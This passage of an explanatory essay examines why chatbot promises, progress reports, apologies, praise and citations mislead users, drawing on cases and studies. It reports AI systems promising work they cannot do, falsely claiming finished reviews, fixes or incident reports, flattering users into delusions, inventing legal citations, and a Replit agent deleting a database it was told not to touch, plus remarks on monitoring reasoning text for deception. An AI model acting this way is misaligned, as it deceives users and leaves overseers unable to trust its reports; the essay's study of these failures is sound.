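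The evaluation organization METR makes a similar case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It accepts that readers can't take everything in the reasoning text at face value, but argues that the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR recommends treating the text as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, not as a story about its reasoning. One commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objected that following a planted hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The commenter added that a complicated scheme to deceive its developers would be much harder to carry out that way. The paper limits its conclusion to tasks that don't require reasoning text, and says that monitoring might still help to notice undesired behavior.

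If a model's reasoning text describes a plan to trick a user into granting it access to a computer, a developer has good reason to investigate, though the absence of such a plan proves little. Ordinary users usually worry about simpler influences, such as a remark in their own question. Someone who wrote "I think it's B" won't learn much from the reasoning text about whether that remark swayed the answer. They can learn more by asking the question in several new chats, with the remark in some and without it in others.

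## "It will be ready tomorrow": promises, progress reports and apologies

Reasoning text describes work that supposedly happens while the user waits for an answer. Chatbots also write about work that will happen later ("It will be ready tomorrow"), work under way ("I'm finalizing the upload") and work already finished ("Done"). If the work never arrives, they write an apology. A model can write all of this when no work is happening.

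### Sixteen days on a book

A Reddit user called Emotional_Stranger_5 spent two and a half months adapting stories from Indian mythology as a gift for underprivileged children nearby. According to PC Gamer's *I have been fooled*, the user wanted ChatGPT to improve the writing and add illustrations, and worked with it for 16 days, believing it was assembling a 700-page book. The user then asked on Reddit how to download the supposed 487 MB file, and other users explained that it didn't exist.

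The figure of 487 MB presumably came from ChatGPT, since there was nothing to measure. It probably helped to convince the user, because someone who gives an exact file size normally has grounds for it, like the friend who names a town instead of saying "somewhere in the South of France". PC Gamer's reporter suspects that the 700 pages had no basis either, because few people could write that much in under three months.

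The reporter then asked ChatGPT for an illustrated *Moby-Dick*. Like a cheerful project manager, it asked for the text, style instructions and a file format. It made a sample page that he could download, with placeholders where the pictures would go. But when he asked for the whole book, it asked more questions about his preferences and wrote that its advanced PDF tools were temporarily unavailable. The sample showed only that ChatGPT could make a single page within a single reply, whereas a good sample from a human illustrator suggests that the rest will follow.

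Another user posted a full transcript on OpenAI's forum under the title *Human behavior of misguide or cheating in ChatGPT?* The user had asked GPT-4o to put a new name and colors on a picture of a food kiosk before a meeting with the builder. ChatGPT wrote that the user could come back later and that it would say when the design was ready. Ten minutes later it wrote that it hadn't started. It then estimated that the design would take a few hours to a day and offered a progress update in about an hour. After that hour passed, it offered an update in another hour or two.

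This went on for more than 20 hours. ChatGPT called one deadline its "final and firm commitment". When the user said that someone thought the system wasn't working, ChatGPT replied that the system was fine and that it had only misjudged the time. Eventually the user wrote that the design must be finished by now, and ChatGPT agreed that it was. It announced the upload several times before writing that it could not create or upload image files.

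Many of these replies accept the assumptions in the user's message. When asked how long such a job usually takes, ChatGPT gave an estimate, as if it had done many of them. When asked what time it was, it wrote that it had no clock, but promised an update within two hours in the same reply. The user later said that 47 minutes remained, and ChatGPT thanked them for keeping track.

In TechRadar's *I can't actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, a journalist describes uploading nine photographs of printed tables to ChatGPT. The tables had about 250 entries on Britain's first registered black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. ChatGPT mentioned that Google Docs could convert them but strongly recommended doing the job itself, and wrote that its next message would contain a link to the spreadsheet. When no link had come after an hour, he asked how much longer it would take. ChatGPT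 said two to three hours, but he still had no spreadsheet the next day.

Programmers have had the same experience. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, Andrew complains that ChatGPT says it will return with finished code and doesn't. One user who replied relies on ChatGPT to make up for memory problems, so they may not notice for weeks that something never arrived. They put the number of broken promises at over a thousand.

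People post about such cases because something went wrong, so the posts can't show how often chatbots make promises they can't keep. But they do show how the harm arises. The user with memory problems relied on the chatbot to remember the work as well as do it, so nobody was left to notice that the work was missing.

### Why the promises keep coming

In an ordinary chat, the model stops working when its reply ends. If the user writes "Is it done?" two hours later, the model starts again from the same conversation with that message added. There is still no design, because nothing was running during those two hours.

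The model now has to continue a conversation in which a contractor has promised a design and the client is asking for it. In human writing, the next line is usually a reassurance, an excuse or a new date, and rarely an admission that the contractor was never able to do the work. Each new promise also becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes another promise more likely.

TechRadar's journalist suspects that ChatGPT makes such promises because it is built to be helpful. A forum user thinks a promise counts as completing the task when the model has nothing better to offer. Neither of them tested their explanation, but both explanations fit what is known about post-training, in which raters may reward a willing tone without knowing whether the work will follow.

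The model often makes the first offer. In the kiosk conversation, it listed four changes it could make and proposed to start on them, and in the spreadsheet case it steered the journalist away from a tool that might have worked. Between people, an offer implies that the speaker can do what they are offering. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which analyzed 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users, found that conversations in which users took up the model's suggestion became four times as common over the period studied. Most of these suggestions may be sound, but users who follow more of them have more chances to accept an offer the model can't fulfill.

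Reminding the chatbot sometimes works, which makes the misunderstanding harder to correct. One forum user told the chatbot that a few hours had passed and that they were ready to see the work, and it produced the work. The reminder had started a new reply, and the job was presumably small enough for the model to do within that reply. The model had done nothing during the hours of waiting, but the user saw what they would have seen from a contractor who had been working. Another user tried reminders for two days and got only more promises.

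A better test is to ask for the unfinished work. A person who is halfway through a drawing can show what they have done. When the kiosk's owner asked to see the progress so far, ChatGPT had nothing to show and wrote that it would start immediately. Emotional_Stranger_5 decided to do the book one page at a time and not to believe a file existed until it arrived. The journalist also got his table one page per reply.

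### Products that do keep working

Since 2025, the same promise has been true in some products. The developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he tried ChatGPT's new scheduling feature that January and was emailed a reminder he had set up. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes team agents that run in the cloud and keep working while their users are away.

OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, go further. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can work in the background (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). They were at first available only on more expensive plans, but reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers in December. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a Dot that watches someone's internet bill, reports a price rise and looks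 for a better deal.

A Dot's "I'll let you know if the price goes up" can be an ordinary forecast. It may still be wrong, as a person's can, because the agent may get stuck or miss the increase. A plain chat under the same ChatGPT brand, with no scheduling tool, can produce the same sentence but can't check the price later or send an alert. People can now make the opposite mistake too. The journalist's conclusion that ChatGPT can't work in the background outside its agent mode was reasonable for the chat he was using, but someone who applied it to a Dot might redo work the Dot was already doing.

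A model can have enough information to tell these situations apart. Willison found that the scheduler was a tool described in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. When the model uses the tool, it creates a task in a standard calendar format, and that task exists regardless of what the model writes in its reply. A user can therefore rely on "I'll remind you on Friday" if their scheduled tasks include a reminder for that day. Developers could train a model to write such a sentence only after creating the task.

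OpenAI seems to have tried a simpler rule for ordinary chats. Unofficial copies of ChatGPT's system prompt from August 2025 tell the model that it can't work in the background, and forbid it to estimate how long future work will take or to ask users to wait. The journalist probably uploaded his photographs later than that, because he passed the time with a television season that came out in January 2026. If the rule was still in force then, the model didn't always follow it. A rule like this would also be wrong for a Dot, so it has to vary with the product.

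OpenAI's more general published rules, the Model Spec (2025), allow a model to depart from the truth only as a last resort, either to protect information marked as confidential or when a user is trying to trick it into revealing hidden instructions. An invented delivery date meets neither condition. The rules also normally allow a model to tell users which tools it has, so it makes sense to ask about them before waiting, although the model's answer could also be wrong.

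In one of the document's examples of good behavior, a user asks the model to analyze customer feedback and post a summary on the company's public blog. The model replies "I'll get right on it!", then points out the privacy risks, proposes four steps and asks whether the plan sounds right. The example is about privacy, and checking first is sensible. But a user who read only the opening words and closed the app would think the work was under way, when the model needed their answer before it could start.

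### "Done"

A report of finished work should be easier to check than a promise, because there should be a result to inspect. In 2025, the research group Transluce published cases in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had no way to take. Today's coding agents can take many such actions, and their software records every command, so researchers can compare an agent's report with what it did.

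The review tasks in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, where agents left files unopened in about two-thirds of runs, were well within the agents' abilities. All the files fitted into the text each model could take in at once. The test counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else, and the instructions asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. The models differed in how they reported the gaps:

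| Model | Incomplete reviews (out of 100) | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Grok usually didn't mention that it had skipped some files. This could still mislead readers, because they would expect a reviewer who had skipped files to say so. When Opus 5 and Fable 5 skipped files, they almost always stated whether the review was complete, but they falsely claimed a full review more often than they disclosed the gap.

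The same sentence can therefore be much better evidence from one model than from another. Suppose every complete review included the claim "I read every file". The claim's likelihood ratio as evidence of a complete review would then be 82/8, or about 10, for Grok, but only 53/39, or about 1.4, for Fable 5. These are upper limits, since some complete reviews may not have included the claim. Some counts may also be slightly off, because a language model did the sorting.

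Agents that falsely claimed to have read every file missed the defects researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of files read, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Delegation also adds a second report that may be wrong. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in the paper, Opus 5 can pass on claims from those agents without verifying them.

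*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined real projects instead of test tasks. In a random sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. A long report with one exaggeration counts the same as a thoroughly false one, so the share of unreliable claims could be much lower than 37%.

In one of the paper's cases, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist when the program needed them. A colleague who said this would usually have tested the fix, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The agent's routine had thrown away every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but its claim about the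 effect was wrong.

The researchers classified 339 disputed claims, and 69% of them overstated success. Sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's response and working time.

The researchers found these cases by looking for conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong. They checked each claim against the agent's records instead of relying on the admission, and left 56 of the original 395 unclassified because the records were not enough to establish what had happened.

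The researchers also tested whether a model could do this checking. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% against the human judgments, on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. With a detailed procedure based on the errors the researchers had found, it scored 93%. Someone who has the record of an agent's work can try the first version by giving the report and the record to a model in a new conversation.

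### Explanations after the fact

When something goes wrong, people naturally ask what happened. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make any changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent admitted the deletion and said the data could not be restored. He tried the ordinary rollback function anyway, and it worked.

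People give extra weight to a statement that makes the speaker look bad, because someone at fault usually has reason to play down the damage. An agent that reports a total loss can seem honest for the same reason. But Replit's backup system determined whether the data could be restored, and the agent's admitting the deletion was no evidence either way. Denials can be false too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had denied an action it had taken.

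ChatGPT correctly told the TechRadar journalist that it couldn't continue working once a reply had ended. But in the same message, it told him that he had paused the work by asking how long it would take. That second claim was invented, because there was no work to pause if nothing runs between replies, and it put some of the blame on him.

In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, the linguistics student Eirik Erdal (2025) looked at how users react to such accounts. He searched WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for cases in which users noticed an error and pursued it over several messages. He found 24 and analyzed excerpts from six in detail.

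The thesis takes its title from a user who had received three dead links to a laptop maker's support page. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologized and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. The user moved on without commenting on the explanation, so the transcript doesn't show whether they believed it.

Another user, after a series of dead links, asked whether ChatGPT had made up websites. "You got me there!" it replied, and apologized for misleading the user, who called this a "dick move" and left. Erdal argues that the confession changed how the user saw the earlier errors. The system had been unable to find a link, but the user left thinking it was competent and dishonest.

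This confession was at least partly accurate, because the links were invented. The user had also opened the conversation with a long prompt telling ChatGPT to play a character who makes up answers when it doesn't know them. But the user accused ChatGPT of intending to deceive, and nothing in the conversation shows that intent.

Chatbots don't accept every accusation. When a third user asked whether a wrong asteroid number was a hallucination, ChatGPT answered that it was not a hallucination "but rather an error in the information provided", though the difference between the two is unclear.

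Whether ChatGPT apologized could depend on how the user worded the correction. One user was writing about a Canadian court case on the right to stop medical treatment. When the user wrote that a paragraph was incorrect, ChatGPT apologized, told the user they were right, and produced a new paragraph that was still wrong. Later, the user only asked for another paragraph that didn't mention the family's involvement, which ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT made the change without apologizing.

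Erdal uses the term "performative accountability" for this pattern, in which a user treats the chatbot as answerable for an error and it replies as an answerable person would. He chose conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which users persisted, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current chatbots can search the web, so they probably give fewer dead links, but the later GPT-4o gives the same kind of apology in the kiosk conversation.

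A chatbot can also apologize for something that never happened. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on AI Weirdness, describes a new conversation in which the author told ChatGPT that a giraffe had turned out to be a poor chief executive. She wrote that the board wanted an explanation and an apology for ChatGPT's recommendation to hire it. ChatGPT had never made that recommendation, but it replied that it had paid too much attention to charisma and "a commanding physical presence". If a chatbot apologizes just as readily when it has done nothing wrong, its apology can't help a user find out whether it made a mistake.

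Training can make admissions more informative. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results from five tests of whether a version of GPT-5 trained in this way made things up:

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
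| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Made nothing up | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its inventions, but it also falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases where it had invented nothing. A confession was therefore about 4.5 times as likely when the model had invented something as when it hadn't. In these tests, roughly 78% of the answers with a confession contained an invention. These calculations are approximate because the published figures add up to only 95.3%. The method can't reveal every error, because a model won't confess to something it doesn't recognize as wrong.

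An admission is probably also more reliable if the user didn't suggest it. The coding agents described earlier volunteered their reports of unfinished work, and the records never contradicted them. The giraffe's critic and the user with the dead links had both told ChatGPT what to admit to. A neutral question such as "Which of these links did you open?" at least doesn't supply the answer, but the record of the agent's actions is still better evidence than its reply.

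### What an apology changes

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) compares chatbots' apologies with the most serious kind that people make, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve features of such an apology. The person apologizing acknowledges the facts and the harm, accepts responsibility, and recognizes the principle they violated. They also feel regret and commit to making amends and not doing it again, even when tempted. The other extreme is the recorded message that apologizes for the delay while a caller waits for the bank to answer.

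ChatGPT's apologies to the kiosk's owner included wording for many of the elements on Smith's list. ChatGPT acknowledged the long wait, took "full responsibility", expressed regret and wrote that there would be no more delays. It then missed the next deadline and apologized again in much the same terms. If a person did this, others would soon stop accepting their apologies.

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't truly apologize. An apology requires attitudes about oneself, and they see a chatbot's "I" as an echo of the first-person language in its training text. This argument depends on whether a model has anything like beliefs, which is unsettled, but another of their arguments doesn't. Readers can learn useful facts by treating a chatbot's statements as if they were assertions, a kind of make-believe that Fintan Mallory describes. If they pretend that a chatbot's apology is sincere,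 they learn only about an imaginary character.

They allow that a chatbot's apologies would carry information about the world if it apologized more for serious mistakes than for small ones and refused to apologize when it had done nothing wrong. The confession training is a step in that direction, since a confession from that model is evidence that it made an error, but the confession still doesn't commit the model to anything.

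An apology can affect later replies in the same conversation because it becomes part of the text that the model continues from. If the apology names the mistake correctly, the model may avoid repeating it. The user's correction often has a larger effect. The person writing about the court case got a usable paragraph only after pasting in 175 words from a reliable source.

An apology normally changes nothing outside the conversation unless the product saves it for later chats. In the kiosk transcript, the notice "Memory updated" appears four times, but never next to an apology. It appears when the user mentions the meeting, when the conversation returns to English, and when the user chooses the colors and the position of the rotisserie.

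The developer can make the changes that the model's apology only describes, by retraining the model, changing its instructions or removing its access to something it has damaged. Replit's chief executive called the deletion of Lemkin's database unacceptable and said that the company had begun separating development databases from live ones.

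## Praise and assurances taken as an independent judgement

Praise from a person is informative because the person could have withheld it. If an editor who rejects most manuscripts calls yours excellent, you learn something about the manuscript. You learn less if your grandmother says the same, because she would probably have said so anyway.

Training on users' approval can push a chatbot towards the grandmother's position. Suppose people click a thumbs-up when a chatbot praises their business plans. People with bad plans are pleased by the praise too, because they usually don't know that their plans are bad. If post-training reinforces whatever earned approval, it reinforces praise for both good and bad plans. The likelihood ratio of praise then falls towards 1, and at 1 the praise is no evidence of the plan's quality. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree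 with or flatter users regardless of merit. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models side with people who are in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these writers had. On average, the eleven models tested sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Even if they also sided with every writer who had behaved well, they would be only about twice as likely to say "you did nothing wrong" to a writer in the right as to one in the wrong. Hearing it would then raise the probability that the writer was in the right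 from 50% to 66%. The forum can be wrong too, and the researchers asked the models for only a verdict, so an ordinary reply might have been more balanced.

Criticism from a flattering model can be much better evidence than its praise, because the model seldom criticizes good work.

### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, which wrote more than a million words to his 90,000. The New York Times analyzed the transcript, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the Times report.

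Brooks began by asking ChatGPT a question about pi. When he remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks its tone changed here from fairly straightforward to flattering. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, and together they developed a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT claimed that it had used the theory to break the encryption that protects banks. It had first written real programs, but when these made little progress, it reported success anyway. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for the Times and was not persuaded.

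Brooks hadn't finished high school, and he had doubts from the first night. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". By the Times's count, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

A friend who is asked "Are you really sure?" may go back over the reasons and notice a mistake, so a second yes adds some evidence to the first. ChatGPT produced each answer by continuing the same conversation, which contained more excitement each time. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on the scene so far. Fifty replies that all continue one story are not independent checks, so together they may be little better evidence than the first.

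Brooks was suggesting that he might be wrong, so the model wasn't simply agreeing with him when it told him he was "not even remotely crazy". Cheng and colleagues describe a broader pattern, social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the person instead of the statement. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". Both replies contradict the user while flattering them.

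*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that on May 13 Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. It answered, "No, I’m not role-playing—and you’re not hallucinating this." People are expected to stop joking when someone asks in earnest whether they are, and a friend who didn't would lose some trust, so "I'm serious" normally rules out play. But an actor can say "I'm serious" on stage because it's in the script, and a model that is continuing a thriller can produce the same sentence for a similar reason. Brooks therefore couldn't tell from ChatGPT's assurance whether it was role-playing.

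Brooks also asked ChatGPT whether it realized how much of a "hype man" it had become. "Guilty as charged, Captain," it replied. People who admit to exaggerating usually go on to give a more sober opinion, and Brooks felt better for a moment. But when he wrote that he needed human help and must have lost his mind, ChatGPT went back to complimenting him.

Brooks's older brother thought Brooks was having delusions of grandeur, but ChatGPT listed reasons why the brother was mistaken. Several friends saw screenshots and were excited, and one wrote, "You might be onto something!" They were judging ChatGPT's account of the theory, so their enthusiasm was hardly an independent opinion.

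Google's chatbot Gemini gave Brooks an independent judgement, but only on the second attempt. He first asked a leading question, and Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. The same is true of many hopeless theories, but a person who thought the theory was hopeless would normally say so, which makes the reply sound like an endorsement. On May 24, Brooks opened a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical case. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. He spent the next half hour relaying arguments between the two chatbots, until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was fake.

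The fresh start seems to have mattered more than the choice of chatbot. When the Times gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. That test used fewer than 20 messages at a time and went through the developer API instead of the ordinary apps. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people use. Even a new chat may not be a fresh start, because ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, could bring in material from earlier chats. A user who wanted a second opinion from ChatGPT would have had to turn it off first.

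### "I have reported this"

After the story collapsed, Brooks told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT promised to pass the conversation on to the company at once, and wrote that it had flagged the exchange as a "high-severity incident" for a person to examine. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT replied that the conversation had automatically set off an internal flag and that ChatGPT had also triggered one manually, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* (Wilkins).

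None of this had happened. ChatGPT couldn't start a human review or see the system OpenAI uses to flag conversations. "I have reported this" describes an act, as "Done" does in a coding agent's report. Brooks had an extra reason to believe it, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product and an employee who receives a complaint can normally pass it on to a colleague.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the whole transcript. He knew ChatGPT hadn't had this ability when he was there, but he found its claims to have it so convincing that he asked the company whether it had been added. OpenAI confirmed it had not. Brooks had also sent a complaint himself, and after several automatic replies he received one that seemed to come from a person.

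### How typical the case is

Adler applied OpenAI's safety tools to a stretch of more than 200 messages from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. These rates come from one conversation, so they can't show how often such conversations occur.

Michael Lines alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT kept encouraging his religious delusions after he told it he was worried about being delusional (Ars Technica, *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus*, 2026). OpenAI has estimated, in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million users. The estimate includes signs from any cause, and many of these people might have shown the same signs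 without a chatbot.

Researchers quoted by Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that the people in the reported cases were already close to serious mental illness. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other.

It is unclear how vulnerable Brooks was. He had no history of mental illness, but the psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought his cannabis use was significant, which he disputes. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. His friends' excitement suggests that a person didn't need to be ill, or to spend 300 hours chatting, to find the praise persuasive.

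### Advice with the verdict fixed in advance

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how flattering advice affects users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that someone had described on Reddit, where users judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

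| Experiment | Participants | Felt more in the right after approval by | Less willing to make amends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The live chat is the clearest evidence of misreading. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two chatbots, one instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The verdict was fixed before the participant typed anything, so it was equally likely whether or not the participant was in the right (a likelihood ratio of 1). It still made a difference of about one point in how participants judged themselves. Some may have been responding to the chatbot's arguments, which could have been sound even though the verdict was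 fixed.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the difference could arise partly because disapproval made people doubt themselves. The researchers say readers often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does compare an affirming chatbot with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides, but it studies how users come to feel about talking to other people.

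In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" and "free from bias" about as often as the disapproving one. Neither was objective, since both had been instructed which side to take. In the experiment that varied the label, approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

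In the live chat, participants also rated the approving replies 9% higher in quality than the disapproving ones, and said they were 13% more likely to use the approving chatbot again for similar questions.

### Readers who notice the flattery

Some readers do notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and the two sets of ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. But these people were answering direct questions about flattery, which someone seeking advice about a quarrel may not be thinking about.

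Skepticism about the source gave participants little protection in Cheng's second experiment. They trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when they believed an AI had written it, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much it changed their view of the conflict.

Warnings had a similar result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both versions lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations compared with no banner, and lowered moral trust (belief in its integrity) by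 0.16 to 0.18. A banner that said only "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect.

Participants who saw the sycophancy warnings rated themselves 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations less in the right, which could be chance. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them, which is a little stronger than their results support. They had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15, and the plausible ranges for the two warnings extended to 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings may help slightly, but they clearly don't cancel the effect of an adviser that always takes the user's side.

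### Since the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users complained that its praise had become absurd. The chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "it glazes too much", and within days the company went back to an earlier version because of the flattery.

It apparently changed the chatbot's standing instructions too. In copies described by Fortune (2025), the old instructions were to "match the user’s vibe", and the new ones were to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Adler told Fortune that the underlying problem was the way companies train models to be helpful.

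The timing supports him. The rollback removed an extreme case of an existing tendency. The flattering replies in Cheng's imagined conflicts came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, months before the bad update, and Brooks's conversation began on May 6, about a week after the rollback.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and said it had tried to reduce sycophancy, among other things. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Milton reports that the company later said work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut improper responses to distressed users by 65% to 80%. That figure is OpenAI's own, and it covers people in distress, not people who want an opinion on a business plan. Anthropic told the Times that it was training Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern about grandiose ideas. Some users disliked the change at OpenAI, and members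 of one Reddit group held virtual funerals for their GPT-4o companions.

Recent studies still find plenty of sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated how flattering various models' replies to 60 opening messages were and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time. It covered only first replies, so it doesn't show what happens after 300 hours of conversation. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model older than today's leading ones, with different standing instructions. They measured how often it matched an opinion the user stated, and how often it answered factual questions correctly after a user repeatedly argued for another answer.

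| Instructions | Matched the user's opinion | Right after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None added | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of these versions or a mildly supportive one. In another, 198 people got feedback from the same versions on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version, which had no added instructions. The flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed small differences. But these results suggest that a company would gain little approval by making its chatbot more flattering than it already is, and could lose some by making it more candid.

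Users can instruct the model themselves to put accuracy first. They can also leave out whose work it is. Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which models gave more favorable feedback when users said they had written the text.

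## Citations taken as proof that someone has read the source

When a person cites a source, readers normally assume that the source exists, that the writer has read it and that it supports the claim. People sometimes copy references from other papers without opening them, but they seldom invent a source, because that takes effort and can ruin a career. A language model can produce a reference even when all three assumptions are false.

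### How a reference can look right

Legal citations follow a strict pattern. "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" gives the volume, the series of law reports, the first page, the court and the year. A model without a search tool writes such a citation token by token, as it does the rest of its answer. If lawyers have cited a case thousands of times, the most likely numbers are probably the correct ones. If the case is obscure or doesn't exist, the model can still fill in the pattern with a plausible volume and page.

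Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references from 2025 alone cited works that don't exist. The invented references disproportionately credited already prominent scholars, as we would expect if models favor names that appear often in their training text.

When a chatbot has a search tool, software fetches web pages and adds their text to the conversation, so the model can copy a real address instead of composing one. The cited source therefore usually exists, but the model still writes the sentence before the link, and that sentence may not be based on the cited page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots' answers mixed claims supported by the cited pages, claims supported by uncited search results, and claims supported by neither,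 which may have come from the models' training.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known citations invented by a language model come from a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

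Judge Kevin Castel's 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research. ChatGPT first argued his point without citing any cases. When Schwartz asked it to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", it made them up. He had worded his requests as if such cases existed.

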